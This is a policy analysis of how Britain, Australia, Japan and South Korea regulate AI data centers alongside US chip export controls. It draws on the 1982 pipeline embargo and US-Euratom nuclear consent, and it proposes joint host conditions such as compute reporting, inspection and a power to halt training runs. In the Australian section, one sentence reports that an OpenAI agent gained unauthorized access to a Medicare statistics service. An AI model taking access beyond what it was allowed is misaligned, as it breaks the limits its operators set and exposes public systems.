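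The enterprise category would catch some private training sites of the kind that may escape the EU's NIS2 Directive. The British threshold still leaves room for serious work, however. A GB300 performs about 2,500 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. If a developer ran 5,000 of them at 40 percent of that speed, 10²⁶ operations would take

10²⁶ ÷ (5,000 × 0.4 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵) = 20 million seconds

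or just under eight months. A company could thus train a model at the diffusion rule's threshold in a private British data center that the bill did not cover.

Operators above the thresholds would have to manage risks to their systems and report significant incidents to Ofcom, the communications regulator, including near misses that could have had a significant impact. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that operators must send an initial notification within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, with copies to the National Cyber Security Centre, and then tell the customers likely to have been harmed. Ofcom could enter premises, interview staff and impose fines, including daily ones. Services that handle secret or top secret data for the government are exempt.

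Ofcom's inspectors would have the access to a building that BIS wanted under its 2024 program, but they would use it to check whether the site could withstand an attack or a power failure, not whether a tenant had a Chinese parent company. The theft of model weights would probably be a reportable incident, but a Chinese customer openly renting 1,000 H100s would not be.

None of this is in force. Parliament did not pass the bill before the session ended in April 2026, and the government carried it over to the next. It passed its third reading in the Commons on June 16, according to Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook* (2026). The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on November 24, and the Lords were due to return to the bill on December 7. Even after it becomes law, the data center duties will need secondary legislation, which will also define a "significant" impact.

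### Proposals to add AI safety powers

The bill is about cybersecurity, but members of both houses have tried to use it for AI safety. Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed an amendment that would have let ministers acquire "last-resort powers" to shut down data centers, or AI systems running in them, in an emergency. The powers were intended for a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose 'kill switch' to shut down rogue AI systems*. Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords, and ITPro's *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* quotes him calling them a "vital safety net".

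The UK government rejected the idea of a kill switch because blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. This is a good argument against relying on a kill switch to stop a model that already runs in a dozen countries. It is weaker when the only copy is in a British data center, for instance during training, because cutting the power there would stop it. Only the host government could do that quickly, and US export rules contain nothing comparable.

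On October 19, however, the government tabled an amendment that would give it an AI power of its own. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI cybersecurity incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads it as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. Both descriptions could be accurate, since the power may be wider than its stated purpose. The government plans to consult industry on secondary legislation. Britain would have the same difficulty with a developer in California that BIS has abroad. It could demand answers and threaten the company's British business, but its officials could not enter an American building without American consent.

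The same package would limit international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. British regulators could then presumably pass inspection findings to American officials, but not to Japanese or South Korean ones.

### Investment screening and AI Growth Zones

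Britain already has powers over who owns a data center. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, a buyer must obtain clearance before taking more than 25 percent of a business in any of 17 sensitive areas, including data infrastructure. A deal completed without the required clearance is void. Ministers can also attach conditions to their approval, such as limits on who may enter the site or see its data. These conditions could resemble the security terms of a US licence.

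For the mandatory part, Parliament defined data infrastructure mainly as facilities that serve certain public bodies, although the government proposed in 2025 to widen the definition. The mandatory part also doesn't cover an American company that builds a new data center, because the company buys no existing business. Ministers can choose, case by case, to review a purchase of land or equipment that worries them.

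The British government offers its best terms in AI Growth Zones, areas where it helps developers obtain planning permission and grid connections. It looked for sites that could reach at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and it has promised cheaper electricity for data centers in zones in Scotland and northern England. The published criteria cover power, land and local benefits but include no test of AI models, even though a developer that needs half a gigawatt would have a strong incentive to accept one. In November 2026, the government replied to a parliamentary petition that it had no intention of banning new AI data centers and preferred to examine projects case by case, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Royaume-Uni rejette une pétition réclamant l'interdiction de nouveaux datacenters* (2026).

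### Australia's expectations

Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory safeguards on high-risk AI and relied mainly on existing law, with a new AI Safety Institute to advise the government. In March 2026 the plan's approach to data centers followed, in the Australian Government's *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* (2026). The government set five expectations for new or expanded data centers:

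- serve the national interest, including national security and data sovereignty
- secure new clean energy generation or storage to offset demand, and pay a share of grid costs
- use water efficiently and report on it
- train and employ Australian workers
- give Australian start-ups, small businesses, researchers and non-profits access to computing "on favourable terms"

In one general sentence on security, the government says operators should protect sensitive data, prepare for disruptions, and limit physical and digital access to authorized people. The diffusion rule, by contrast, required a response to alarms within 15 minutes and banned windows. The government does not mention testing AI models, protecting their weights or reporting dangerous behavior.

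The law firm Pinsent Masons points out that the expectations create no new legal obligations, and Conventus Law adds that they don't change existing ones. The federal government encourages compliance by prioritizing proposals that closely match the expectations, and it will not prioritize energy-intensive proposals that don't. A year's delay could cost a developer more than many fines would. But the incentive is strongest before construction. The document does not specify what happens if an operator wins priority and later raises its prices, for example, and it sets no minimum share of computing for local users.

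Some older Australian laws bind operators. Under the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018, data centers that hold important data for governments or other critical businesses must manage risks and report the most serious cyber incidents within 12 hours. The Act may not cover a cluster that only trains models. Foreign investors also need the Treasurer's approval to start or buy a business that the law treats as sensitive for national security, and the Treasurer can attach conditions. This is the existing Australian power most like an export licence, because the government can set terms for a particular company and enforce them afterwards.

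### Japan and South Korea

Under Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, the government asks companies to cooperate with its AI policy. It can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and give guidance to the companies involved, but the Act has no fines. Other laws will affect a foreign operator more. It may have to notify the government before investing in a Japanese data processing business. Energy conservation law sets large data center operators a target of 1.4 or less for power usage effectiveness, slightly looser than Singapore's 1.3. The government also encourages companies to build outside the crowded Tokyo and Osaka regions. None of these rules requires an operator to check what models its customers train.

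South Korea goes further. Under the decree that implements its AI Basic Act, the Act's safety duties apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet other tests, including how advanced the model is and how seriously it could affect people's lives, safety or rights. This computing threshold matches the one in the diffusion rule and is ten times the one at which the EU presumes a systemic risk. Developers of these models must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each model's life, set up a system to respond to accidents, and report the results to the science ministry.

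Large foreign AI companies without a Korean office must appoint a local representative. A company counts as large if, for example, its worldwide revenue exceeded 1 trillion won (about $700 million) in the previous year. The maximum fine under the Act is 30 million won (about $20,000), less than the cost of one GB300 chip with its share of the rack, and the government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. Compliance will depend more on corrective orders and on companies' wish to stay on good terms with the ministry than on fines.

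Like the EU's AI Act, the Korean law regulates AI models more than data centers, and it applies to conduct abroad that affects Korean users. It is less clear whether the law imposes duties on a foreign company that trains a model in a rented Korean data center but offers it only in other countries.

South Korea also requires new data centers that draw 10 megawatts or more to have their effect on the grid assessed. It extended its disaster planning rules to the largest data centers after a 2022 fire at a data center near Seoul cut off the country's most popular messaging service for days.

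### The technology agreements of autumn 2025

The United States signed a "Technology Prosperity Deal" with Britain on September 18, 2025, with Japan on October 28 and with South Korea on October 29. All three are non-binding memoranda that cover AI and other subjects, such as quantum computing and nuclear or fusion energy.

The US memoranda with Britain, Japan and South Korea contain little about export controls. The British memorandum concentrates on joint research, secure AI infrastructure and cooperation between the British and US AI testing institutes. It depends on progress with a broader trade deal of May 2025, in which the two governments said they intended to cooperate on export controls and investment security. The Japanese and South Korean memoranda aim to promote exports of American and partner AI technology to other countries, and to protect sensitive technology from rivals. None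 of the three requires the ally to copy US controls, as the unratified Malaysian trade agreement would, and none guarantees that chips will remain licence-free.

Washington suspended its agreement with Britain in December 2025, reportedly over Britain's digital services tax and food standards, and it is unclear whether the suspension has formally ended. The agreements with Japan and South Korea appear to remain in place. South Korea also promised, in a joint fact sheet of November 2025, that its digital rules would not discriminate against American companies. The country could still apply its AI Basic Act to them, but a condition that applied only to American cloud providers would probably bring a complaint.

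| Host | US licence needed for most AI chips? | Main host conditions in force | Any condition on AI safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | No | Planning and grid permission; clearance for some acquisitions | None for data centers; the October 2026 clause is not yet in force |
| Australia | No | Investment approval; security duties for some sites; non-binding expectations on energy, water and local access | No |
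| Japan | No | Investment notification; energy efficiency target | A general duty to cooperate, without fines |
| South Korea | No | Grid assessments; disaster planning for the largest sites | Yes, for developers of the largest models, with small fines |

The second column leaves out the exceptions for Chinese-owned buyers and large rentals to Chinese companies.

### Whether host conditions fill a real gap

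The case for host conditions is stronger in these countries than in Malaysia, where an operator's US export licence may already contain the security terms that the Malaysian government would set. If Britain requires operators to report intrusions within 24 hours, it adds a duty that they do not owe BIS, and a duty to test models would add even more.

American companies bring some protection with them. Cloud providers have reason to guard their server halls if they want to keep their customers, and chip suppliers must ask about suspicious buyers in Tokyo as they do in Johor. But neither gives the host government a right to inspect the site or learn what went wrong. The hosts have so far done little to fill this gap, and none clearly requires a safety test because a company trains a model on its territory.

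This caution may be deliberate, because an ally that annoys Washington could lose its supply of chips. Some evidence supports this fear. In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American technology and chips to countries with digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. Britain has such a tax, and a few months later it lost its technology agreement with the United States, at least for a time. Washington also introduced and withdrew the diffusion rule within four months, and South Korean chipmakers lost the special status of their plants in China despite the alliance. No treaty or licence protects these hosts from a similar change.

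The evidence does not show that the United States has penalized a country for placing a security or safety condition on data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatened in November to downgrade countries that "tolerate evasion" of its rule, and a host that inspects its data centers is less likely to be one of them. The allies have also been bolder than the objection implies. South Korea brought its AI law into force during tariff negotiations with Washington, and ten months after its technology agreement was suspended, Britain proposed to inspect foreign AI companies. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* records that on June 16 the Commons rejected, by 255 votes to 77, a proposal for a strategy to reduce reliance on foreign technology. Fear of the United States is only one of many reasons a government with a majority might defeat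 such a proposal.

Competition for investment, which would exist even if US export rules never changed, probably explains more of the restraint. Britain offers discounted electricity and Australia offers faster approvals because developers can build elsewhere. A government that hopes to attract a 500-megawatt site will hesitate to add conditions that its neighbors do not impose.

The risk also depends on which condition the host sets. Rules requiring guards, access logs and incident reports serve American aims and apply equally to every operator. A demand to examine an unreleased American model or obtain its weights for testing would be far more likely to provoke Washington. Avoiding strict conditions also gives a host little protection. Thailand and Singapore had no demanding AI safety conditions for data centers, and both still lost licence-free access in November.

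## Two earlier clashes: the 1982 gas pipeline and nuclear fuel in Europe

No allied government is known to have ordered a data center to ignore an American export rule. But in 1982 several allies told their companies to ignore one that covered equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, and Washington withdrew the rule within five months. A longer dispute over American nuclear fuel in Europe lasted from 1978 to 1996. In the nuclear field the United States also let other inspectors take the place of its own, which it has not done for AI chips.

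### The ban on pipeline equipment

In the early 1980s, companies in France, West Germany, Italy and Britain had contracts to supply turbines and compressors for a pipeline from Siberia to western Europe. After Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, President Reagan required a licence for American oil and gas equipment bound for the Soviet Union. The Commerce Department issued no licences, so the requirement amounted to an embargo (Cogswell, *In the Wake of the Pipeline Embargo*, 1984). The embargo stopped General Electric from shipping rotors that the European manufacturers needed (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

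On June 18, 1982, Reagan extended the ban to foreign subsidiaries and licensees of American companies. His statement, published by the Reagan Library (1982), gave the lack of progress in Poland as the reason. Cogswell adds that the allies had just failed to agree on sanctions of their own. The new rules covered:

- re-exports of American equipment from other countries
- exports of non-American equipment by any company that Americans owned or controlled, wherever it was incorporated
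- exports of foreign equipment based on American technical data, if the manufacturer paid an American company for the data or had agreed to follow US export rules

The last of these resembles the foreign direct product rule that now covers AI chips. The ban also applied to existing contracts, so a manufacturer that obeyed it could owe the Soviet buyer damages.

In a February 1982 paper, released as the CIA's *Clarification of the Scope of the December 30, 1981 Sanctions* (1982), the State Department opposed extending the sanctions to subsidiaries and licensees, warning that this would be "extremely divisive" among the allies. It also called the legal authority over licensees "murky".

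The European Community (1982), the forerunner of the EU, protested on August 12 that the rules broke international law. A state may normally regulate conduct on its own territory and by its own nationals abroad. A company incorporated and registered in France is French, regardless of who owns its shares. The Community also wrote that "goods and technology do not have any nationality", so using an American patent or component did not bring a European company under American law. It objected even to companies' promises to follow US export rules, because Washington was using private contracts to extend its jurisdiction. Suppliers of AI chips now routinely ask foreign buyers for similar promises.

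### Governments that ordered companies to deliver

Dresser France, a subsidiary of the Texas company Dresser Industries, was making compressors for the pipeline. Its parent told it to obey the American ban. On August 23, the French government used its requisition powers to order the subsidiary to deliver the compressors, with criminal penalties if it refused. Dresser went to court in Washington the same day to try to prevent American sanctions on the subsidiary, according to Judge Joyce Hens Green's order in the case, but failed. Three compressors left Le Havre by ship on August 26.

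Britain used the Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980, which Parliament had passed mainly in response to American antitrust cases. The Act lets a minister forbid British businesses to comply with foreign measures that threaten Britain's trading interests. On August 2, the trade secretary, Lord Cockfield, issued directions under the Act to four companies, including the turbine manufacturer John Brown Engineering. These companies then risked a fine in Britain if they complied with the American restrictions.

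This was the plainest form of legal override, because an American rule prohibited the delivery and a host-state order required it, so the company had to break one of them. The host-state orders probably suited some of the companies. John Brown, for example, wanted to fulfil its contract and could now tell the Americans that it had no choice.

### The Sensor judgment

In the Netherlands, the conflict reached court through an ordinary contract dispute. Sensor Nederland, a Dutch company with an American parent, had agreed to sell 2,400 strings of geophones to a French company, Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles. Geophones detect vibrations in the ground and help locate oil. These were bound for the Soviet Union, and Sensor refused to deliver them, arguing that the American ban excused it.

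The president of the District Court in The Hague ruled against Sensor on September 17, 1982, in summary proceedings. He first found that Dutch law governed the contract, because the seller was Dutch and the parties had not chosen another law. A Dutch court could still take account of a foreign prohibition closely connected with the contract, but not if the foreign state had exceeded its jurisdiction under international law. The headnote of the case report, *Compagnie Européenne des Pétroles SA v. Sensor Nederland BV* (online 2021), lists the grounds on which the United States might have had jurisdiction, and the judge rejected each of them:

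- **Nationality.** Sensor was incorporated and based in the Netherlands. Under a 1956 treaty between the two countries, that made it a Dutch company.
- **Protection of the state.** A country may act against some foreign conduct that threatens its security, but Washington had imposed the ban for foreign policy reasons.
- **Effects.** The judge did not see how a non-American company's export of non-American goods to the Soviet Union could have direct and unlawful effects in the United States.

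He ordered Sensor to deliver the geophones or pay 10,000 guilders for each day of delay.

The judgment would be of limited help to a data center operator. It was an interim decision by a single court, and its point about effects concerned goods that did not originate in the United States. An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan is a foreign product that contains American technology. The Community's statement about nationality would cover such a chip, but the Dutch judge did not need to rule that broadly. BIS also justifies its chip controls largely on national security grounds, so a court today would find it harder to dismiss the argument about protecting the state.

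### Penalties and retreat

The Commerce Department responded by denying companies "export privileges", meaning access to American goods and technology. *United States* (1982) records the orders against companies in France, Italy, West Germany and Britain. The first orders, against Dresser France and its French customer Creusot-Loire, applied to all American goods. Within weeks Washington narrowed them to oil and gas equipment. A September 3 newspaper report in the New Zealand archive Papers Past predicted only "limited sanctions" against John Brown, whose turbines were being loaded onto a Soviet freighter in Scotland. The narrower orders suggest that officials were already trying to limit the damage, although the Heritage Foundation's *Standing Firm on the Pipeline* (1982) praised the government's toughness.

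Reagan lifted the controls on November 13. He announced that the allies had agreed not to sign new contracts for Soviet gas while they studied alternatives, to strengthen their joint controls on strategic goods, and to coordinate their export credits. France said the same day that it was not a party to any such agreement. The allies' companies kept their pipeline contracts. Cogswell notes that because the controls had ended, American courts never settled whether they were legal.

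Congress responded in 1985 by limiting the president's power to interrupt existing contracts through foreign policy controls. Those limits did not cover national security controls, and Congress repealed most of the underlying law in 2018. An operator with a Chinese customer therefore cannot rely on them when the February 2027 deadline arrives.

### Why defiance would be harder with AI chips

The European governments could order delivery because the equipment was in European factories. General Electric had shipped some of the rotors before the first ban, and the French company Alsthom-Atlantique could make more under licence. The European Community argued that the ban would hardly delay the gas, because the Soviets could finish the pipeline with their own technology and meet the first deliveries through existing pipelines. A European government could protect AI chips already in the country,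 but if the US blocked further shipments, it could not order a local factory to produce a substitute for Nvidia's GB300, because no European company makes one.

How long the equipment lasts matters for the same reason. A gas compressor can run for decades, so a company that delivered one in 1982 had met most of its customer's needs. AI chips age much faster, so even a denial order that covered only advanced chips would harm an operator more with each year it stayed in force.

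A host state would still have some power over installed chips. It could forbid an operator to cut off a Chinese customer, much as Britain forbade John Brown to stop work. The customer would then keep using the chips from abroad, and there would be no shipment to block. Defying the United States in this way would therefore be easier than delivering compressors, but the operator would be just as exposed to American penalties.

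In 1982 the allies also shared a strong interest in the gas and the factory jobs, and four large economies resisted together. Renting computing power to Chinese AI companies matters less to most of the allies, and the EU has said it plans to work with Washington to prevent technology leaks. The EU's blocking statute, a later measure similar in purpose to Britain's 1980 Act, does not list the chip controls.

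### American fuel and Euratom's inspectors

Used reactor fuel contains plutonium. A country can separate the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing, and use it in new fuel or in weapons. The United States therefore supplied reactors and fuel only to countries that promised peaceful use and accepted safeguards, the checks meant to detect diversion to weapons. By the end of 1959 it had such agreements with 42 countries, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Most of the agreements gave American inspectors access to sites and records.

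Washington made an exception for Euratom, the nuclear community that France, West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries had founded in 1957. Under Euratom's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States of America* (1958), the United States offered up to 30,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and a credit line of up to $135 million. Euratom promised not to use American material for any military purpose, and checked this itself. Euratom had to approve facility designs, require operating records, and employ inspectors with access "at all times" to places, data and people. The United States helped set up the system, could consult and exchange visits with Euratom, and could end the cooperation if the system stopped being "mutually satisfactory".

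The United States now checked Euratom's inspectorate more than individual reactors, which it accepted partly because it wanted European integration to succeed. Sterling Cole, the IAEA's first director general, opposed the arrangement as self-inspection and feared that other regions would demand the same. His objection had some merit, since Euratom's members were overseeing their own industries. But a Euratom inspector might be an Italian checking a German plant, which is more independent than a national agency checking companies its own government wants to promote.

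### How the IAEA replaced American inspectors

In 1958 Japan asked the IAEA to take over the American safeguards there. Japan, the United States and the IAEA signed an agreement in September 1963 (*Agreement Between the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Government of Japan*, "The World and Japan" Database, 1963). The two governments notified the IAEA of each shipment, and the agency added the shipment to an inventory unless it replied within 30 days that it could not apply safeguards. While an item was on the inventory, the United States suspended its own safeguards rights over it.

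Washington kept some protection because its rights were only suspended, and either government could end the agreement with six months' notice. If Japan broke its promise, the IAEA could ask the United States to demand the equipment back. In exchange, Washington lost some information, because the IAEA could not share what it learned about Japan without Japan's consent.

The United States then insisted on IAEA safeguards in all new or amended agreements except those with Euratom. Fischer's *History of the IAEA* reports that every partner but Japan objected at first. They preferred American inspectors, whom they knew, to strangers who might come from hostile countries. They gave in largely because they still depended on American nuclear supplies. By mid-1970, the IAEA's board had approved safeguards agreements with 32 states, covering 68 research reactors and 10 power reactors.

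The handover ended duplicate inspections, but it did not let the IAEA decide what a country could do with its fuel. In 1977, Japan had to negotiate with Washington before it could start reprocessing American-supplied fuel at its Tokai plant, although it had accepted IAEA safeguards long before.

Some duplication returned in Europe when the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 required the IAEA to safeguard all nuclear material in member states without nuclear weapons, where Euratom was already inspecting. The two organizations took six years to negotiate their agreement and bring it into force. In the IAEA Bulletin (1997), Fischer, a former IAEA official, proposed leaving ordinary power reactors to Euratom while the IAEA checked that Euratom was doing its job. He admitted that this contradicted the principle, still firm after decades of cooperation, that each organization had to reach its own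 conclusions.

### Eighteen years of argument over consent

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978 tightened the American terms. For instance, partners now had to get US consent before reprocessing American-supplied fuel or sending it to a third country. The president also had to try to renegotiate older agreements. Such agreements do not by themselves guarantee supplies, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission still licenses the exports (Congressional Research Service 2026).

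Euratom's agreement with the United States did not require American consent to reprocessing, and Euratom's members refused to add that requirement. They considered it an intrusion into their decisions about their own energy supply, according to *Proposed U.S.-EURATOM Agreement* (1996), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. American delays in approving individual requests made them more suspicious. US law required the consent clause, but the president waived the requirement each year for Euratom, the United States' largest group of partners, so that trade could continue.

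The waivers could continue only as long as the old agreement, which expired at the end of 1995. Formal talks on a new one began in 1992. In early 1994 the Europeans asked for a waiver in the new agreement too, but Secretary of State Warren Christopher refused, promising flexibility instead. According to the European Commission's *Commission Communication to the Council Concerning the Conclusion of an Agreement* (1995), the EU held an average of 341 tonnes of plutonium in 1994, of which 106 tonnes (about 31 percent) was subject to American conditions. The Commission estimated that a lapse of many years could put up to 10 billion ECU (the euro's predecessor) of European business at risk. It thought a short lapse would do little harm, because Europe depended less and less on American supplies.

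Trade in American nuclear material stopped on January 1, 1996, after the old agreement lapsed. It could resume only when the new agreement took effect on April 12, the date given in Euratom's *Agreement for cooperation in the peaceful uses of nuclear energy* (1996).

### Consent given once, in advance

The settlement left the United States with a right of consent that it could rarely use. The United States consented in advance to reprocessing at four listed plants in France and Britain for the life of the agreement. Euratom could add plants by notifying Washington and confirming that they met the safeguards and security requirements. Only the president could suspend the consent, after consultations and on objective evidence of a serious threat to American security or a significant increase in proliferation risk. The European Commission called the consent "de facto irrevocable" in normal circumstances,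 and GAO found it hard to imagine events serious enough to justify a suspension.

The two sides also worked out how much Euratom would report. American officials expected an annual figure for US-origin material across the whole community, without a breakdown by country or plant. That is far less than the half-yearly reports in BIS's 2024 data center program.

The 1978 law did not say what form consent had to take, which made the compromise possible. In 1988, GAO decided that a similar agreement with Japan did not satisfy the law, but the Senate declined to block it. Eight years later, GAO concluded that the Euratom agreement met the law's consent requirements. Greenberg (2019), in *U.S. Law, Advance Consents for Reprocessing and the "Timely Warning" Standard*, describes the whole period as a "systematic dismantling" of American policy. The "timely warning" standard concerns whether the United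 States would learn of a diversion well before a country could build a bomb. Greenberg's criticism identifies a real drawback, because consent given decades ahead stays in force regardless of a plant's later record unless someone is willing to suspend it.

Euratom thus obtained a more secure arrangement than any operator of AI chips has: 30 years of consent, strict limits on suspension and protection against later changes in American law.

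### Where the nuclear comparison fails

Europe could refuse for so long because it had other sources of nuclear fuel and services. In the 1960s, when partners still needed American supplies, Washington got its way on IAEA inspections. Hosts that need AI chips today are closer to the position of those 1960s partners. They might persuade the United States to rely on their inspectors, as Japan did, but they could hardly wait 18 years for better terms.

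Plutonium remains usable in weapons for thousands of years, so a consent right over it is worth a long negotiation. Most AI chips would stop being competitive in less than the six years that Euratom and the IAEA spent on one agreement. An agreement for data centers would therefore have to cover whole categories of future chips, or it would be out of date when it took effect.

Nuclear inspectors can also measure the material they safeguard. In 1967 the IAEA sent ten inspectors to a reprocessing plant in New York State to test the agency's accounting methods on ten tons of used fuel. Fischer writes that they could account for all but 0.3 percent of the nuclear material passing through the plant. If plutonium goes missing, the measured amount no longer matches the records. Counting chips would not reveal misuse in the same way, because a remote customer can misuse chips that never leave their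 racks. An inspector would therefore depend on the operator's records.

The 1963 agreement also referred to a safeguards document that the IAEA's board had approved two years earlier, so Japan and the United States already had rules on records, reports and visits to apply. The document at first covered only reactors of up to 100 megawatts, and the IAEA extended it as its members gained confidence. Data centers have general cybersecurity standards, but governments have not agreed on what an inspector should check to show that nobody is misusing AI chips. Until they do, BIS has no foreign inspection result it could accept in place of its own.

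## A joint allied set of conditions compared with US licence terms, item by item

Researchers have proposed ways to check how companies use AI chips, but no group of allied governments is known to have adopted them as joint conditions for hosting data centers. How such conditions would fit with US export rules therefore has to be inferred from the proposals and from cases where US export rules and host-state conditions have already interacted.

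### Where the conditions come from

A plausible joint set would have eight conditions: customer identification, facility security, compute reporting, notice of large training runs, safety testing, inspection, a power to halt a run, and computing capacity reserved for local users.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield 2025, written in 2024) contains most of the joint conditions. Developers would tell the government before starting a frontier training run, describe their security, report large data centers and large foreign cloud jobs, and share the results of safety tests. Audits and inspections would come later, and governments would halt runs that broke the rules. Belfield would also deny advanced chips to countries without a certified regime of this kind, so that export controls would enforce safety rules, which they do not do now.

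The proposal for customer identification is older. Egan and Heim argued that the US government should make cloud companies identify large customers, much as banks do. As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains, a provider would count the chip-hours each customer used and set warnings at fractions of a threshold, without looking at the customer's data or code. On GB300 chips running at 40 percent of their peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take

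10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 3,600) ≈ 27.8 million chip-hours

so a provider might set its first warning at 14 million. A customer could avoid the warning by splitting the work between providers or countries. This is a good argument for joint conditions, because several hosts could add up their counts and a single host could not.

Later proposals give cloud companies more duties. *Beyond Training* (2026) summarizes work in which they secure the hardware, keep records, verify compliance and enforce the rules. It also points out that customer checks suit large training jobs better than the everyday use of finished models, which involves huge numbers of small automated requests. It cites the further objection that capable models with published weights make control through cloud providers partly obsolete. A joint set of conditions could therefore do more to control new training runs than to control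 models that anyone can already download.

The condition on reserved local capacity comes from Australia, which said in March 2026 that it expects large providers to give local start-ups and researchers access on favourable terms. Australia has since begun to replace its voluntary expectations with law. In July, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that large data centers would have to put as much power into the grid as they use, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). His department sought comments in September on a paper, *Getting it right* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Data Center Rules Proposed for Sites Above 30MW*, reports thresholds of 30 and 100 megawatts and expects legislation in early 2027. The consultation also covers the safety of frontier models, according to International Business Times' *Australia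 Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026).

On November 10 Albanese announced duties for frontier developers and a new regulator, after an OpenAI agent gained unauthorized access to a Medicare statistics service in June. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the duties include security controls, risk assessments, incident reports and third-party evaluation of models. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) quotes him calling the safeguards mandatory. None of this is law yet. If Australia passes it, the American response will be the best evidence so far of whether an ally can add safety conditions and keep its licence-free access to chips.

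### The eight conditions and the American terms

BIS rarely publishes the conditions in individual licences, so the table's US column draws on BIS's general rules and the few licence terms that are public.

| Joint condition | What US terms demand | Effect of a host's demand | Case that shows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer identification | Location of customers' headquarters and ultimate parents; research into owners | Repeats; can contradict if privacy law blocks disclosure to BIS | European Union |
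| Facility security | Conditions in some licences; nothing for most licence-free buyers | Adds in Britain; may repeat in Malaysia | Britain's data center bill |
| Compute reporting | Half-yearly reports in the 2024 program; monthly supplier reports for US firms in five countries | Adds where no licence applies; otherwise partly repeats | 2024 program |
| Notice of large training runs | No general duty | Adds; Washington may object to the contents | AI diffusion rule, which would have required permission at some sites |
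| Safety testing | No general duty | Adds | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
| Inspection | Possible checks by US officials, mainly in licence cases | Repeats for chips; adds for models; can contradict if inspectors need controlled information | Singapore's joint inspection of Megaspeed |
| Power to halt a run | No emergency power over a run; BIS can stop later shipments | Adds | British proposals for a kill switch |
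| Reserved local capacity | No such duty, but a limit on computing for Chinese companies | Adds; contradicts if the host insists on a customer BIS forbids | Australia's expectations |

Customer identification overlaps with US practice even where exports need no licence. According to Morgan Lewis, BIS treats it as a warning sign if a cloud provider cannot affirm that its users are not headquartered in China, or if a data center cannot show that it has enough power, cooling and space for the chips. A grid permit from the host state could help an honest operator show this.

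The hosts would need a common standard for facility security. Belfield points to a scale from the research institute RAND that runs from SL1 to SL5. At SL3, a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, but he wrote in 2024 that no company had reached that level. The highest levels require help from intelligence agencies, so an American laboratory in Sydney might have to choose between Australian and American advisers, or persuade the two governments to work together.

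Safety testing is the easiest addition to defend, because BIS has no comparable requirement and the results are useful outside the host country. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) describes Christoph's argument that companies can follow one country's AI rules without changing their conduct elsewhere. Frontier models may be an exception, because reducing a risk can mean changing the model.

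Small sites could be exempt from most of these conditions. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends first excluding hardware that could not support a large training run, then checking how the rest is used.

### Inspectors who need export-controlled information

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how an inspection could work. The operator first submits its inventory, a map of the racks and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. Inspectors then check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. The sample can be small. If 5 percent of a site's chips were missing, the chance of finding at least one gap in a sample of 60 would be

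1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95 percent

provided that the inspectors chose the sample themselves and nobody had forged the numbers. Forgery is a real danger. In 2026 US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. They allegedly showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers, while one of them posed as an assistant from the site's law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore advise inspectors to confirm that the equipment works. A stronger test is to have a running chip prove its identity cryptographically.

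The more closely inspectors examine the hardware, the more likely they are to need "technology" that the EAR control, which includes information needed to develop or produce a controlled chip. Looking at equipment counts as a release of technology only if it reveals such information. Seeing a serial number or a power reading almost certainly wouldn't reveal any, but seeing an unpublished circuit design could.

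The obstacle is larger in Malaysia than in Australia. Morrison Foerster notes that the licence requirement for Malaysia and the four other countries added in November also covers related software and technology, so a Malaysian inspector might need a licence to read a document that an Australian inspector could normally read without one. Nationality matters too, because showing controlled technology to a Vietnamese citizen who works for a Malaysian regulator can count as a reexport to Vietnam.

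A host law that entitled inspectors to every technical document could put the operator in breach of either that law or US export law. The host could avoid most of this conflict by listing the records it needs, such as serial numbers, customer contracts, chip-hours and electricity use, and excluding chip designs. To share anything more, the operator or its supplier could apply for a US licence that named the inspecting agency.

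Most of these records come from the operator, who could falsify them. Electricity data is harder to falsify because the grid company has its own meter. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that large training runs draw high power steadily for long periods. However, a busy site that answers users' questions might look similar, and using power data to identify training runs becomes less accurate when a developer spreads a run over several providers. Inspectors would therefore need to compare the meter readings with customer records and interview staff.

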